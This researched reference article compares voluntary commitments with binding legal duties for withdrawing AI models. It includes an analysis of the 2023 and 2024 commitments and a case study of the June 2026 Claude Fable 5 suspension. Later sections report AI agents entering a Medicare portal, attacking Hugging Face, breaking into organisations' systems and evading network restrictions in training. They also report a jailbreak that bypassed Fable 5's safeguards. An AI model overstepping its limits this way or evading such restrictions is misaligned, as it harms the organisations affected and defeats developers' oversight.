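# Voluntary cooperation or binding duty: how AI developers respond when a government asks them to withdraw a model

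## What a withdrawal request is, and how to compare goodwill with duty

Governments sometimes believe that an artificial intelligence (AI) model already in public use is dangerous, for example because it might help criminals break into computer networks or give competent advice on making a pathogen. They then have two broad ways to get the model withdrawn. They can ask its developer, the company that built it, and rely on goodwill, or they can invoke a law that obliges the developer to act.

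Withdrawal means ending or restricting access to a model already in use. It ranges from blocking a few users or switching off one function to shutting the model down worldwide. A withdrawal request is a government's call for such a step that the developer can refuse without legal penalty, whereas a withdrawal order is legally binding. The difference matters most for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models of their time, because few companies make them and many people and businesses may depend on a single one.

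Several of those companies have made voluntary commitments, which are published promises that no court or agency enforces as such. It is an open question whether such promises lead to faster and more reliable withdrawals than a legal duty would, and which arrangement does more damage when the government has its facts wrong.

### How a developer withdraws a hosted model

ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on hosted models, meaning models on servers that the developer or a cloud partner controls. A user's question goes to a data centre, where the model computes the reply. The user never holds a copy of the model, so whoever controls the servers can cut off access to it.

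The most drastic way for a developer to cut off access to a model is to stop processing all requests, so that apps built on it get an error message instead of an answer. A developer can also block particular accounts or all traffic from a region. Another option is to keep the model available but disable one function. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives the example of Google, which paused Gemini's generation of images of people in February 2024 after a problem with its output. A developer can also return all users to an earlier version. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes the safety framework of the chipmaker NVIDIA, which lists this step and discontinuing a model among its responses to significant misuse.

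Narrow measures work only if the developer can tell which users they cover. Network addresses show roughly where someone is, and billing details often show who is paying, but neither shows citizenship. That is why Anthropic disabled Claude Fable 5 for every customer after a US order in June 2026 targeted foreign nationals' use of the model, according to eWeek's *US Directive Forces Anthropic to Disable Fable 5 Worldwide*.

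The developer also may not control all access to the model. Cloud companies resell frontier models, and software firms build them into their own products. A partner that only forwards requests to the developer's servers loses the model as soon as the developer stops serving it. If a partner runs its own copy, it has to disable that copy itself, so the developer must notify it and needs some contractual right to make it comply. In both cases, customers will want an alternative. GitHub (2026), which offers Claude models in its Copilot coding assistant, suspended Fable 5 there on the same day Anthropic did and kept the other Claude models running.

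### Deployment corrections

The usual way of grading such steps by severity, and preparing them before anything goes wrong, comes from *Deployment Corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), a paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank. *Deployment Corrections* argues that developers need a way to pull back after launch, because tests before release will miss some dangers and users may make a released model more capable, for instance by connecting it to other software. The paper borrows its approach from cybersecurity, where teams prepare for incidents, monitor for them, respond, and afterwards review what happened. Its list of measures, which draws heavily on earlier work by Toby Shevlane and colleagues, has five categories.

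| Category | What the developer might do |
|---|---|
| User-based restrictions | Block particular users or groups, or keep access only for an approved list |
| Access frequency limits | Cap the number of prompts, users or applications |
| Capability or feature restrictions | Filter dangerous outputs, shorten the text the model can take in at once, stop customers from training it further |
| Use case restrictions | Prohibit high-stakes applications, or cut the model off from web browsing and other tools |
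| Shutdown | Take the model off the market, cut power to its servers, destroy it, or bar its return until an independent review |

Developers can combine these measures. O'Brien and colleagues give the example of a developer that finds clear evidence that somebody is using its model to design a dangerous new pathogen. The developer calls an emergency meeting, keeps access for an approved list of safety-critical customers, and moves everybody else to the previous generation of the model until it has fixed the fault. If even the approved customers must lose access, they fall back on ordinary software or human operators. O'Brien and colleagues want a low threshold for gentle measures such as output filters and a high one for shutdown, because a shutdown can break whatever customers have built on the model and could lead to deaths in some industries.

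Companies have shut down models quickly before. Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of toxic output, and Meta pulled its Galactica model after three days because it produced fabricated information. Neither had many users who depended on it yet. O'Brien and colleagues worry that companies will hesitate more once a model is built into a wide range of other products. This worry seems reasonable, since a company that withdraws such a model faces lost revenue, angry customers, and rivals who go on selling.

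The vocabulary has since reached Congress. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, uses the phrase "graduated deployment-corrections framework" and lists measures ranging from slowing a model down to shutting it off. Practice seems to lag behind. According to *AI Security Priorities* (2026), existing models of incident response still do not fit the specific risks of frontier AI, and developers, their customers and regulators still need standard playbooks.

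### Why nobody can recall open weights

Withdrawal works only if the developer controls access to the model. Some developers instead publish open weights, letting anyone download the model's trained parameters, the numbers that determine its output. People with the file and enough hardware can then run the model without contacting the developer again. Deleting the file from the developer's own site does not remove the copies people have already downloaded. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their scheme because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable".

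Developers of open models agree that release cannot be undone. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, a joint effort of the safety organisation Concordia AI and the Chinese developer Z.AI, call release "one-directional" because a company can open a closed model later but can never close an open one. If a released model turns out to belong in their worst risk category, they offer no recall procedure, only responses by the wider community of hosts and users. Corrected versions help only where people choose to install them. An attacker can undo safeguards trained into the model by retraining it on a small number of harmful examples. Researchers are working on weights that resist such tampering, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) says it is uncertain how well these techniques work against real attacks.

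Governments still have some leverage over the largest open models, because these need more computing power than most people own and many users rent it from cloud companies. O'Brien and colleagues propose a "phone line" between governments and those companies. Officials could use it to ask the big hosts to stop serving a model. Private copies would keep running, very possibly in the hands of the people the officials were worried about.

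The order of release also matters. Tse and colleagues report that Z.AI first let vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model in controlled settings, then opened broader access through its own interface, and published the weights last. A withdrawal request could have worked until Z.AI published the weights.

### From a phone call to an order

The mildest form of government pressure is a phone call in which an official passes on a warning to the developer's security team and asks whether the company might do something about it. A written request is firmer because it names the model and the measure requested, and leaves a record. A company that refuses either one faces no penalty, but it risks ill will and, if the danger proves real, a good deal of blame.

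Some requests carry an implied threat. The official mentions a government contract, an investigation, or a formal order that might soon follow. Americans call this jawboning, which means official pressure on a private company to act without a formal order. It still counts as a withdrawal request because no law punishes the refusal itself, but a developer with a lot to lose may see little practical difference between the request and an order.

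The most binding form of request is a formal withdrawal order. The official cites a legal power and sets terms, and a company that disobeys faces fines or harsher penalties. Unlike a phone call, an order may also give the company a decision it can challenge in court.

O'Brien and colleagues wanted developers' emergency plans to take effect as reliably as possible in a true catastrophe. They named voluntary commitments and penalties for noncompliance as alternative ways to back up the plans, but left it to others to decide which works better.

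### Four tests for any arrangement

Time to action is the number of hours between the government's first approach and the moment users lose access. The technical work can be quick, but finding someone with the authority to decide may take longer. *Deployment Corrections* illustrates this with a fictional case in which a model begins giving strange replies between one and two in the morning. The security team diagnoses a hack by five, and the team's leader shuts the model down while the chief executive sleeps, because the company's playbook allows it. Without that permission, the model would have stayed up until someone woke her.

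A second test is how likely the company is to comply. Technology alone cannot settle this, because a shutdown mechanism is of little use to a government if the company that controls it is unwilling to use it. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) examined twenty mechanisms for governing models while they run and found commercial technology in production for fifteen. But he assumed a cooperative operator and users of low to medium capability when he rated their readiness. He found no mechanism adequate against an operator with the resources of a state.

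Governments can mistakenly seek the withdrawal of a model that does not pose the danger alleged, so the harm from a mistaken withdrawal matters as much as speed. The developer loses revenue and may permanently lose customers, while businesses that built on the model lose working products. O'Brien and colleagues listed the concrete consequences of pulling a model among their unanswered research questions. They also suggested a mutual fund, modelled on the clubs through which shipowners pool large losses, to cover part of a company's losses when it has to pull a model.

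The last point of comparison is how easily a withdrawal can be reversed. A developer that has only stopped serving the model to users can start again once it has tested any repair and whoever demanded the withdrawal agrees, but one that has destroyed the weights would have to train the model again. An arrangement that leads to mistakes fairly often may still be tolerable if they are corrected within a day.

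### A formula for the expected loss

These tests pull against each other, and a little arithmetic shows where. The following formula is this reference's own, devised for illustration:

**Expected loss = q·h·(t + (1 − p₁)·d) + (1 − q)·p₀·c**

- q is the chance that the danger is real.
- h is the harm per hour while the model stays available.
- t is the number of hours a developer takes to comply.
- d is the number of extra hours the model stays up after a refusal.
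- c is the cost of a mistaken withdrawal, counted until access returns. Ease of reversal enters here, since a quick restoration makes c smaller.
- p₁ is the chance that the developer complies when the danger is real, and p₀ the chance that it complies when the danger is not.

The first half of the formula is the loss from a dangerous model, which does harm for t hours in any case and for d more hours if the developer refuses the request. The second half is the loss from a false alarm, which is c if the developer complies and zero if it refuses.

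In this example, which uses invented numbers, the danger has a 50% chance of being real (q = 0.5), compliance takes 4 hours, a refusal adds 48 hours, and a mistaken withdrawal costs $400m. Under a legal duty the developer always complies, so p₁ and p₀ both equal 1. Under goodwill it complies with 80% of well-founded requests and 30% of mistaken ones. This assumes that the developer knows its own model and can often tell which requests are mistaken.

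Suppose a dangerous model does $10m of harm an hour. Duty then costs 0.5 × 10 × 4 = $20m in harm and 0.5 × 400 = $200m in false alarms, or $220m in total. Under goodwill, the average delay grows to 4 + 0.2 × 48 = 13.6 hours, which raises the harm to 0.5 × 10 × 13.6 = $68m, but false alarms cost only 0.5 × 0.3 × 400 = $60m, so the total is $128m. If the model does $100m of harm an hour instead, duty is cheaper, at $400m compared with $740m for goodwill.

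The two are equal when the harm from refusing valid requests equals the savings from refusing mistaken ones, which happens at h = (1 − q)(1 − p₀)c / (q(1 − p₁)d). With these numbers, that threshold is about $29m an hour. It rises to about $260m if only one alarm in ten is real. If disabling a single function would stop the harm just as well, and a mistaken request would cost only $40m, the threshold drops from about $29m to about $3m, so a legal duty is easier to defend when the measure is narrow.

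Goodwill does well in the comparison because the developer complies with 80% of well-founded requests but only 30% of mistaken ones. A developer that refuses whenever withdrawal is expensive, regardless of the evidence, would comply with both kinds at the same rate. If that rate is 80%, goodwill costs $228m at $10m an hour, slightly more than duty.

The formula also makes the doubtful assumption that nobody overrides a developer's refusal of a mistaken request. The government does not know that its request is mistaken, so it may respond to the refusal with an order. If it always did, every false alarm would cost the full $400m even under goodwill, and duty would be the better arrangement at any level of harm. Goodwill can be better only if some refusals stand, or at least delay withdrawal long enough for officials to discover their error.

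The other assumption is that both arrangements take the same time when the developer complies. An official can phone the developer at once, but an order needs a legal basis, a draft and a signature. If the harm is $100m an hour, the two arrangements do equally well when the paperwork adds 6.8 hours. If it adds 9.6 hours, the average delay that refusals cause in this example, goodwill does better however great the harm.

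## The 2023 White House and 2024 Seoul commitments: what companies promised and how the promises held

How much voluntary cooperation a government can expect depends partly on what developers have promised. Most leading Western developers have signed at least one of two sets of voluntary commitments. The White House negotiated the first in 2023, and the British and South Korean governments announced the second at the 2024 Seoul summit.

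### The White House commitments

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) contains eight commitments. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in July 2023. Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI followed in September 2023, and Apple in July 2024.

| | What the companies promised | What it offers a government that wants a model withdrawn |
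|---|---|---|
| 1 | Test models, internally and with outside experts, for misuse, societal and national security risks | Possible evidence of danger |
| 2 | "Work toward" sharing information with companies and governments about risks, dangerous capabilities and attempts to get round safeguards | Possible early warning, with no deadline |
| 3 | Protect unreleased model weights from theft | Nothing once a model is in use |
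| 4 | Reward outsiders who report weaknesses | Nothing directly, since the reports go to the company |
| 5 | Help users recognise AI-generated audio and images | Nothing |
| 6 | Publish the capabilities, limits and safety tests of significant new models | Public evidence of danger |
| 7 | Research societal risks and protect privacy and children | A general promise to manage risks "proactively" |
| 8 | Build AI that helps with problems such as climate change and cancer | Nothing |

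No company promised to withdraw a model, on request or otherwise. The testing commitment is the most detailed. It lists dangers from biological weapons to models that copy themselves, but leaves open what a company should do if a test finds one of them. The preamble includes a duty to make products safe "before introducing them to the public", but no similar duty after release.

The commitments were also narrow in scope. Those that concerned particular models applied only to models more powerful than any then on the market, which excluded GPT-4 and Claude 2. For the companies that joined in September, the White House changed the point of comparison to each company's own most advanced model.

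The companies intended to keep these promises until regulations on the same issues took effect, and the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Fortune (2023) noted that nobody had settled who would hold the companies to account. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine expected "some measure of accountability" in the meantime (*White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies*, 2023). The next administration rescinded President Biden's executive order on AI but left the commitments alone, so an American official who invokes them today relies on promises made to the Biden administration.

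### The Seoul commitments

The Frontier AI Safety Commitments of 21 May 2024 had sixteen original signatories. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, IBM, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI, France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and Samsung, China's Zhipu, and G42 and the Technology Innovation Institute from the United Arab Emirates. More companies had joined by February 2025, according to the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

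Each signatory in Seoul agreed to publish a safety framework explaining how it would handle severe risks. Each framework should centre on thresholds, the points at which a risk becomes intolerable unless the company reduces it. The full text, archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), has eight numbered paragraphs, which come closer to addressing withdrawal than anything in the White House list.

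| | What the companies promised | What it offers a government that wants a model withdrawn |
|---|---|---|
| I | Assess risks across a model's whole life | The company should consider the results of evaluations by its home government "as appropriate" |
| II | Set thresholds and monitor how close a model comes to them | A home government may contribute to the thresholds "as appropriate" |
| III | Explain how they will keep risks within the thresholds | Nothing directly, since the company may change the model's behaviour and keep it running |
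| IV | Set out what they will do if a model reaches a threshold and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy it at all | The nearest thing to a promise of withdrawal, with the company as judge |
| V | Keep improving their ability to do all this | Continued checks on whether safeguards still work |
| VI | Assign roles and resources | Possibly a named person to call |
| VII | Publish how they carry out the commitments and share sensitive details with trusted bodies, including home governments | Information |
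| VIII | Explain how, "if at all", governments and other outsiders take part in assessing risks | Nothing, if the company's answer is that they take no part |

In Paragraph IV, companies promise "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they cannot keep its risks below the thresholds. The paragraph does not explicitly mention withdrawing a released model. But a company that keeps a model online is presumably still deploying it, and the signatories also promised to assess risks throughout a model's life, so the promise can reasonably be read to include withdrawal.

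A government's request does not trigger the commitment in Paragraph IV, however. Suppose officials find that a hosted model helps criminals write ransomware, software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays. Paragraph IV leads to withdrawal only if the company's own framework has a threshold for that kind of harm and the company concludes both that the model has crossed it and that no filter or other repair will bring the risk back down. A company that adds a filter it considers sufficient has kept its commitment, even if the officials think the filter is useless.

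The officials may also come from a country other than the one affected. The signatories defined a company's home government as the government of the country where it has its headquarters. If OpenAI's model causes trouble in Australia, the American government is the one with a recognised, though modest, role.

The signatories also reserved the right to change their "approaches (as detailed in paragraphs I-VIII)", provided they explain the change in public. Paragraph IV contains the promise not to deploy, so a company could arguably drop even that promise and still comply with the agreement.

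### What the safety frameworks add

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published after Seoul against 65 weighted criteria. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These scores are less bad than they sound, because the criteria come from industries such as aviation and nuclear power that have had decades to develop their procedures. A company that adopted the best existing provision on every criterion would score only 51%. SaferAI, which did the scoring, had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. Six other companies, including Mistral and Zhipu, had not published the frameworks they promised. Zhipu, now called Z.AI, has since co-written the framework for open-weight models described earlier.

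The criterion closest to withdrawal was whether a company has a clear policy to stop if its safeguards prove inadequate. No company scored above 50%. OpenAI committed to halting development at its highest danger level but left out models already in use. Anthropic named withdrawal as a last resort. Meta promised to stop development if its safeguards failed, but only if its model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so it could keep developing a dangerous model if a rival's was equally dangerous. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the decision almost entirely to xAI.

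Some smaller provisions could matter more in an emergency. NVIDIA committed to regular safety drills, and a company that has rehearsed a shutdown will probably carry one out faster. OpenAI's board can reverse a decision by the company's management. But Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft, Naver and Cohere all scored 10% or less on procedures for escalating an incident.

### Did companies keep the White House commitments?

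The most thorough check so far is *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* by Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025). They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, each based on a verbatim excerpt, and scored all sixteen signatories on each. A company earned a point only if its own publications up to the end of 2024 showed it had done what it promised. Two researchers independently scored each of the 480 company-indicator pairs, agreed on 76% of them, and settled the rest with their co-authors.

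The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80%, Google with 77% and Microsoft with 73%. Apple scored lowest, with 13%. The July 2023 signatories averaged 69% and the September group 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the July group's ordinary business practices already fitted the commitments better, in which case the promises may have changed little.

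Companies did best on marking AI-generated audio and images, with an average of 92%, but half of them got the points despite making no models that generate either. They did worst on protecting model weights, for which the paper gives an average of 17% in the abstract and 23% in the results. The averages differ because Palantir has full marks in the detailed table and zero in the text. Whichever score is correct, at least ten of the sixteen companies had published nothing that earned a point.

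The indicator most relevant to a withdrawal request is probably whether a company shares non-public information with the government. Only OpenAI and Anthropic earned that point, through agreements that gave the US AI Safety Institute, a government testing body, access to their models. All sixteen companies earned a separate point for joining a forum where companies could exchange information, because they had joined the institute's consortium. Joining a consortium is easy, and Wang and colleagues found no evidence that companies passed confidential information to the government through it.

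A low score may also mean only that a company disclosed little. Seven of the eight commitments did not require publication, and a company has good reasons not to describe how it guards its weights. No indicator covers withdrawal, response time or what a company does when it disagrees with officials, so OpenAI's 83% is not an estimate of the chance, in the earlier formula, that it complies with a well-founded request. A company could publish excellent safety reports for years and then fight the first request that threatened its main product.

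An earlier promise gives a more direct test of how companies respond to a specific government request. At the first AI safety summit, held at Bletchley Park in November 2023, four major developers agreed to open their models to testing before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had yet to give Britain's AI Safety Institute that access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*. The test is a small one, because giving early access burdens a company far less than withdrawing a model.

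### Promises that change

A score measures a promise as it stood on one day, but companies revise their frameworks. *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026) tracked 710 commitments through twelve revisions by seven companies. Excluding additions, it found 306 substantive changes, 75% of which weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document.

Zhu also checked whether a reader could learn of each change from the company's own account of the revision. On a strict reading, which requires the account to identify the change and its direction, 64% of changes went unannounced, including 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. On a lenient reading, which accepts a vague mention of the general area, the overall share fell to 30%. The exact figures deserve some caution because Zhu was the only human coder, and the language models that assisted him and checked his coding often disagreed about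 what counted as announced. Those models were also versions of Claude, which is made by one of the companies under study.

Anthropic is the most discussed case. The first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, committed it to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next danger level, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*. On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which dropped the pledge to pause. One executive told TIME that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead", Semafor reported. The company also blamed a lack of effective regulation, according to Firstpost.

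Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) replaced the pledge with a safety roadmap, regular risk reports and rules for outside reviewers. In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) presented the rewrite as a way to make its decisions more transparent and accountable. But Zhu counted 56 commitments that Anthropic had weakened, removed or moved, compared with four strengthened and 26 added. Anthropic publishes a marked-up comparison with most of its revisions, including the three that followed between April and June, but it did not publish one for this revision, its largest.

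Observers disagree about whether Anthropic broke its word. The blogger thezvi reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought it had, and that some concluded no laboratory's safety promises are worth much. In Anthropic's defence, it had revised the policy several times before, and it announced the new version and argued for it openly. The earlier policy also contained a clause, quoted by Stelling and colleagues, that allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a competitor had already released something equally dangerous without them.

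The distinction may not matter much to a government. Officials who in January had counted on Anthropic to pause could no longer do so in March, and the company did not need their consent to make the change. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) argues that such commitments are weak because companies write them, define the risks, choose the tests, and do not have to justify their decisions to any outside body.

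### Could anyone enforce a voluntary promise?

The United States has an indirect legal route through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the national consumer protection agency, which can act against deceptive business practices under section 5 of the FTC Act. Under the agency's 1983 policy statement, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and concerns something that matters to their choices. A company would be an obvious target if it advertised a policy of withdrawing dangerous models while its managers had privately decided never to do so.

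Most real cases would be harder. The FTC would need a claim definite enough to be false, and wording such as "as appropriate" or "may" seldom is. It would also have to show that the claim mattered to customers, many of whom have never heard of the Seoul commitments. A company that openly changes its policy has a good defence, because a promise that was sincere when made does not become a lie when the company later announces a different policy. No company promised in the White House or Seoul texts to obey a withdrawal request, so refusing one would not contradict them.

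The FTC is also slow. In 2011 it charged Facebook with deceiving users about privacy, and it made the settlement final in 2012. The $5 billion penalty came in 2019, after the agency accused Facebook of violating that settlement. A first case usually ends in an order about future conduct, with heavy fines only if the company disobeys. Such an order can require a company to delete its models. In 2021 the FTC required Everalbum, which made a photo app, to delete face-recognition models developed with users' pictures. But that order came long after the company had misused the data, and a similar one would not take a dangerous model offline on the day officials warn about it.

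State law gives some promises firmer backing. Since January 2026, California has required large frontier developers to publish a safety framework, and a developer that violates its own framework faces a fine of up to $1 million per violation. Stelling and colleagues note that it is unclear what counts as a violation. The fine is also small compared with the hundreds of millions of dollars that withdrawing a popular model might cost. California also lets a developer change its framework as long as it publishes the new version with a justification within thirty days. Zhu observes that the justification need not list the individual commitments changed.

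A contract could go further. In *Who Can Say No?*, Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026) propose that companies first publish who can stop a model. A later contract would give an outsider that power, and legislation would eventually make the arrangement permanent. A government that buys AI services could presumably add a withdrawal clause to its purchasing contracts, but a clause covering only the government's own use would leave the model available to everyone else.

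### Companies that stopped by themselves

Events in 2026 also provide evidence of how companies behave, and one case reflects badly on relying on their goodwill. In August OpenAI learned that one of its agents, AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools, had entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It told the Australian government on 10 September, at least ten days later and possibly almost six weeks. Neither set of commitments sets a deadline for such a warning, and the Seoul promise to share sensitive details names companies' home governments, which for OpenAI does not include Australia's.

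This kind of delay comes before any withdrawal request, because officials cannot ask a company to stop something they have not heard about. The earlier formula counts time from the government's first approach, so it omits this delay. If a model kept doing harm during ten days of silence, the delay would add 240 hours, five times the 48 hours that a refusal added in the worked example.

By contrast, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work without being ordered to. After OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face in July, the company paused reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks, for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted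 outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. In September, after an agent got around network restrictions during training, OpenAI announced a broader pause for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported. OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model had not reliably stayed within OpenAI's limits in internal tests, according to a *Wall Street Journal* report relayed by Reuters.

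Rosenbacke and colleagues regard a power to stop that nobody has used or tested as "a claim, not a fact". By that standard, both companies have now shown that someone inside the company can halt training, which their frameworks alone could not establish.

Such companies see their own logs before any official does, and they can act without waiting for a lawyer to draft an order. If they always withdrew a model when the danger was real, a legal duty to withdraw would be unnecessary, because its only effect would be to make them comply with mistaken requests.

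With the invented numbers from the earlier example, a binding duty costs an extra 0.5 × 0.7 × 400 = $140m, because the company must comply with the 70% of mistaken requests that it would otherwise refuse. The duty also prevents the harm caused when the company refuses well-founded requests, which is 0.5 × 48 hours × the hourly harm × the share of those requests it would refuse. If the harm is $10m an hour, relying on goodwill is better if the company would comply with more than about 42% of well-founded requests. At $100m an hour, it would have to comply with more than about 94%.

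The 2026 pauses do not show that any company is that reliable. In each case the company itself had concluded that something was wrong, but a withdrawal request matters most when the government sees a danger and the company does not. The pauses also mostly affected models in training or awaiting release. They must have delayed companies that were competing hard, but no customer's business depended on GPT-6.1 Astra.

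A company also has to notice the problem first. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that OpenAI's engineers saw some unauthorised traffic from the agents in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of its own tests and found three cases, later four, in which Claude models had broken into the systems of real organisations. A duty to obey withdrawal orders would not have helped at that stage, because the government knew even less than the companies. A duty to report incidents promptly might have helped, as the Medicare case also suggests.

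A company's willingness to stop also depends on its competitors. In September 2026 the heads of the largest laboratories argued that none of them could slow down alone, and Anthropic had given a similar reason for dropping its pledge. A legal duty would make a decision to stop easier to defend, because investors could hardly blame a board for obeying the law. The competitive pressure would remain, since an order against one model leaves rival models on sale.

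The argument also covers only the companies that have shown restraint. When Stelling and colleagues surveyed the field, the Chinese developers Alibaba and DeepSeek had neither signed the Seoul commitments nor published a framework, and a government cannot infer what they would do from OpenAI's good behaviour. A general duty would bind reluctant companies within a government's jurisdiction. It would place little burden on a willing company when the danger is real, because that company would have withdrawn the model anyway. A willing company's best objection is that the duty would force it to comply with mistaken requests it would otherwise have refused, and that objection is stronger the more often governments get their facts wrong.

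## The June 2026 suspension of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On Friday 12 June 2026, US officials asked Anthropic to withdraw Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which it had released three days earlier. Anthropic thought the officials had misjudged the danger and kept both models running. That evening the Commerce Department sent a legally binding order, and Anthropic obeyed it while still objecting.

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share one underlying model, which is unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, smaller AI systems that detect dangerous cybersecurity requests and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only vetted organisations could use it, to defend software against attack under the Project Glasswing programme. A jailbreak of Fable 5, a way of prompting the model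 that gets round its safeguards, alarmed the officials.

### From launch to shutdown

Most accounts of that Friday rely on anonymous officials and people close to the company. These include Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Cai and Haslett's *Inside the whirlwind 24 hours* (2026) in Politico, and Herrera and Nolan's *The week that changed AI* (2026) in Fortune. The times of two events are better documented. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the minute the order arrived. A post of the same title by the blogger Willison (2026) includes the log of a script that sent Fable 5 a greeting about once a minute until it stopped answering.

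| Time (US Eastern) | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models | Herrera and Nolan |
| 11 June | Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, tells Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent that Amazon's researchers have jailbroken Fable 5 | People familiar with Amazon, to Herrera and Nolan |
| 12 June, about noon | Officials ask to speak to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei | A person close to Anthropic, to Cai and Haslett |
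| 1 pm | Officials give the company 90 minutes to take both models down | An Anthropic source, to Axios |
| Afternoon | Amodei argues, over three calls, that the jailbreak is a narrow one | Officials, to Cai and Haslett |
| 5:21 pm | The Commerce Department's order arrives | Anthropic, on the record |
| 9:57 pm | Fable 5 answers the script for the last time | Willison's log |
| 9:59 pm | The next attempt fails | Willison's log |

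The call and the order were therefore 4 hours 21 minutes apart. Willison lost access 4 hours 38 minutes after the order arrived, or 8 hours 59 minutes after the call. The interval between the call and the order depends on an anonymous source with a stake in the dispute. Fortune (2026) also reported a 90-minute deadline, citing a source familiar with Anthropic who may have been the same person. The interval between the order and the loss of access is based on a single user, although Axios also reported that users had lost access by about 10 pm.

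One official told Axios that officials had spent hours early on Friday trying to get Anthropic to pull the model. If so, Anthropic had more time to respond to the request than its own account suggests.

### What the failed request shows about goodwill

According to Tom's Hardware, David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote on X that officials had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or take the model down and that Amodei had declined. An anonymous White House official, quoted in *Inside What Led the White House to Slap Export Controls on Anthropic* (2026), said the order was a last resort after officials had begged the company for hours to cooperate.

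A person close to Anthropic denied that the company had ever refused to resolve the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026). Another said the company had "immediately sought to understand the specific nature of the threat" and complained that officials had given no details, according to Demir (2026).

These versions can be reconciled. If a company is still asking what the danger is and arguing that it is minor when the deadline passes, the company and the officials can honestly disagree about whether it refused. Anthropic's complaint about missing details is probably true of the first call but less so of the afternoon. Amazon had already told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Amodei defended the company's safeguards against it on the phone. Anthropic also acknowledged in its statement that it had received "verbal evidence".

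Missing details would matter a great deal, though, because voluntary cooperation did better than a binding duty in the earlier formula only because the developer could often tell well-founded requests from mistaken ones. A developer that does not know what the officials have found cannot do that, so it must either guess or ask for details and let the deadline pass.

Demir reported that Anthropic faced federal licensing restrictions if it missed the deadline, which makes the call a case of jawboning rather than a pure test of goodwill. The request failed despite that threat.

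A smaller request had succeeded a few weeks earlier. Officials had asked Anthropic to cut off a global telecommunications company's access to Mythos, and Anthropic quickly did so, a source close to the company told Herrera and Nolan. The White House told Axios that it had threatened export controls then too, while a source close to Anthropic said no threat had been necessary. Either way, losing one customer is a small loss for a developer compared with withdrawing Fable 5, Anthropic's new flagship, which the company said it had released to hundreds of millions of people.

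Each side also believed the other had broken an informal understanding. Anthropic had told the government several times about the planned launch and heard no objection, according to a source close to the company. Officials told Axios that Anthropic had failed to "honor" a recent executive order on cybersecurity. That order set up voluntary cooperation before releases, so neither side could cite a rule the other had violated.

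Anthropic complied with the Commerce Department's order the same evening, switching the models off without conceding the point. In the order, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by Business Standard. If the company had met the 90-minute deadline, the models would have gone offline at 2:30 pm. Its resistance kept them online for another 7 hours 29 minutes, far less than the 48 hours that a refusal added in the worked example.

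Anthropic declined the government's request, and an order followed the same afternoon. Such a short gap is reassuring if the danger was real, but if it was not, declining gained Anthropic almost nothing.

Like the request before it, the order lacked an explanation. Bloomberg found that Lutnick cited legal provisions but did not say why the restrictions were necessary. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* pointed out that the government had published neither the order nor its reasons. The public could read the letter only because Bloomberg obtained a copy and printed it four days later.

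### How export-control law became a withdrawal power

Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 rather than claiming a general power to order AI models off the market. The Act lets the Commerce Department restrict exports of civilian goods, software and technology that also have military uses. The department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) writes and enforces the rules, called the Export Administration Regulations. Anyone exporting a controlled item needs a licence from the bureau.

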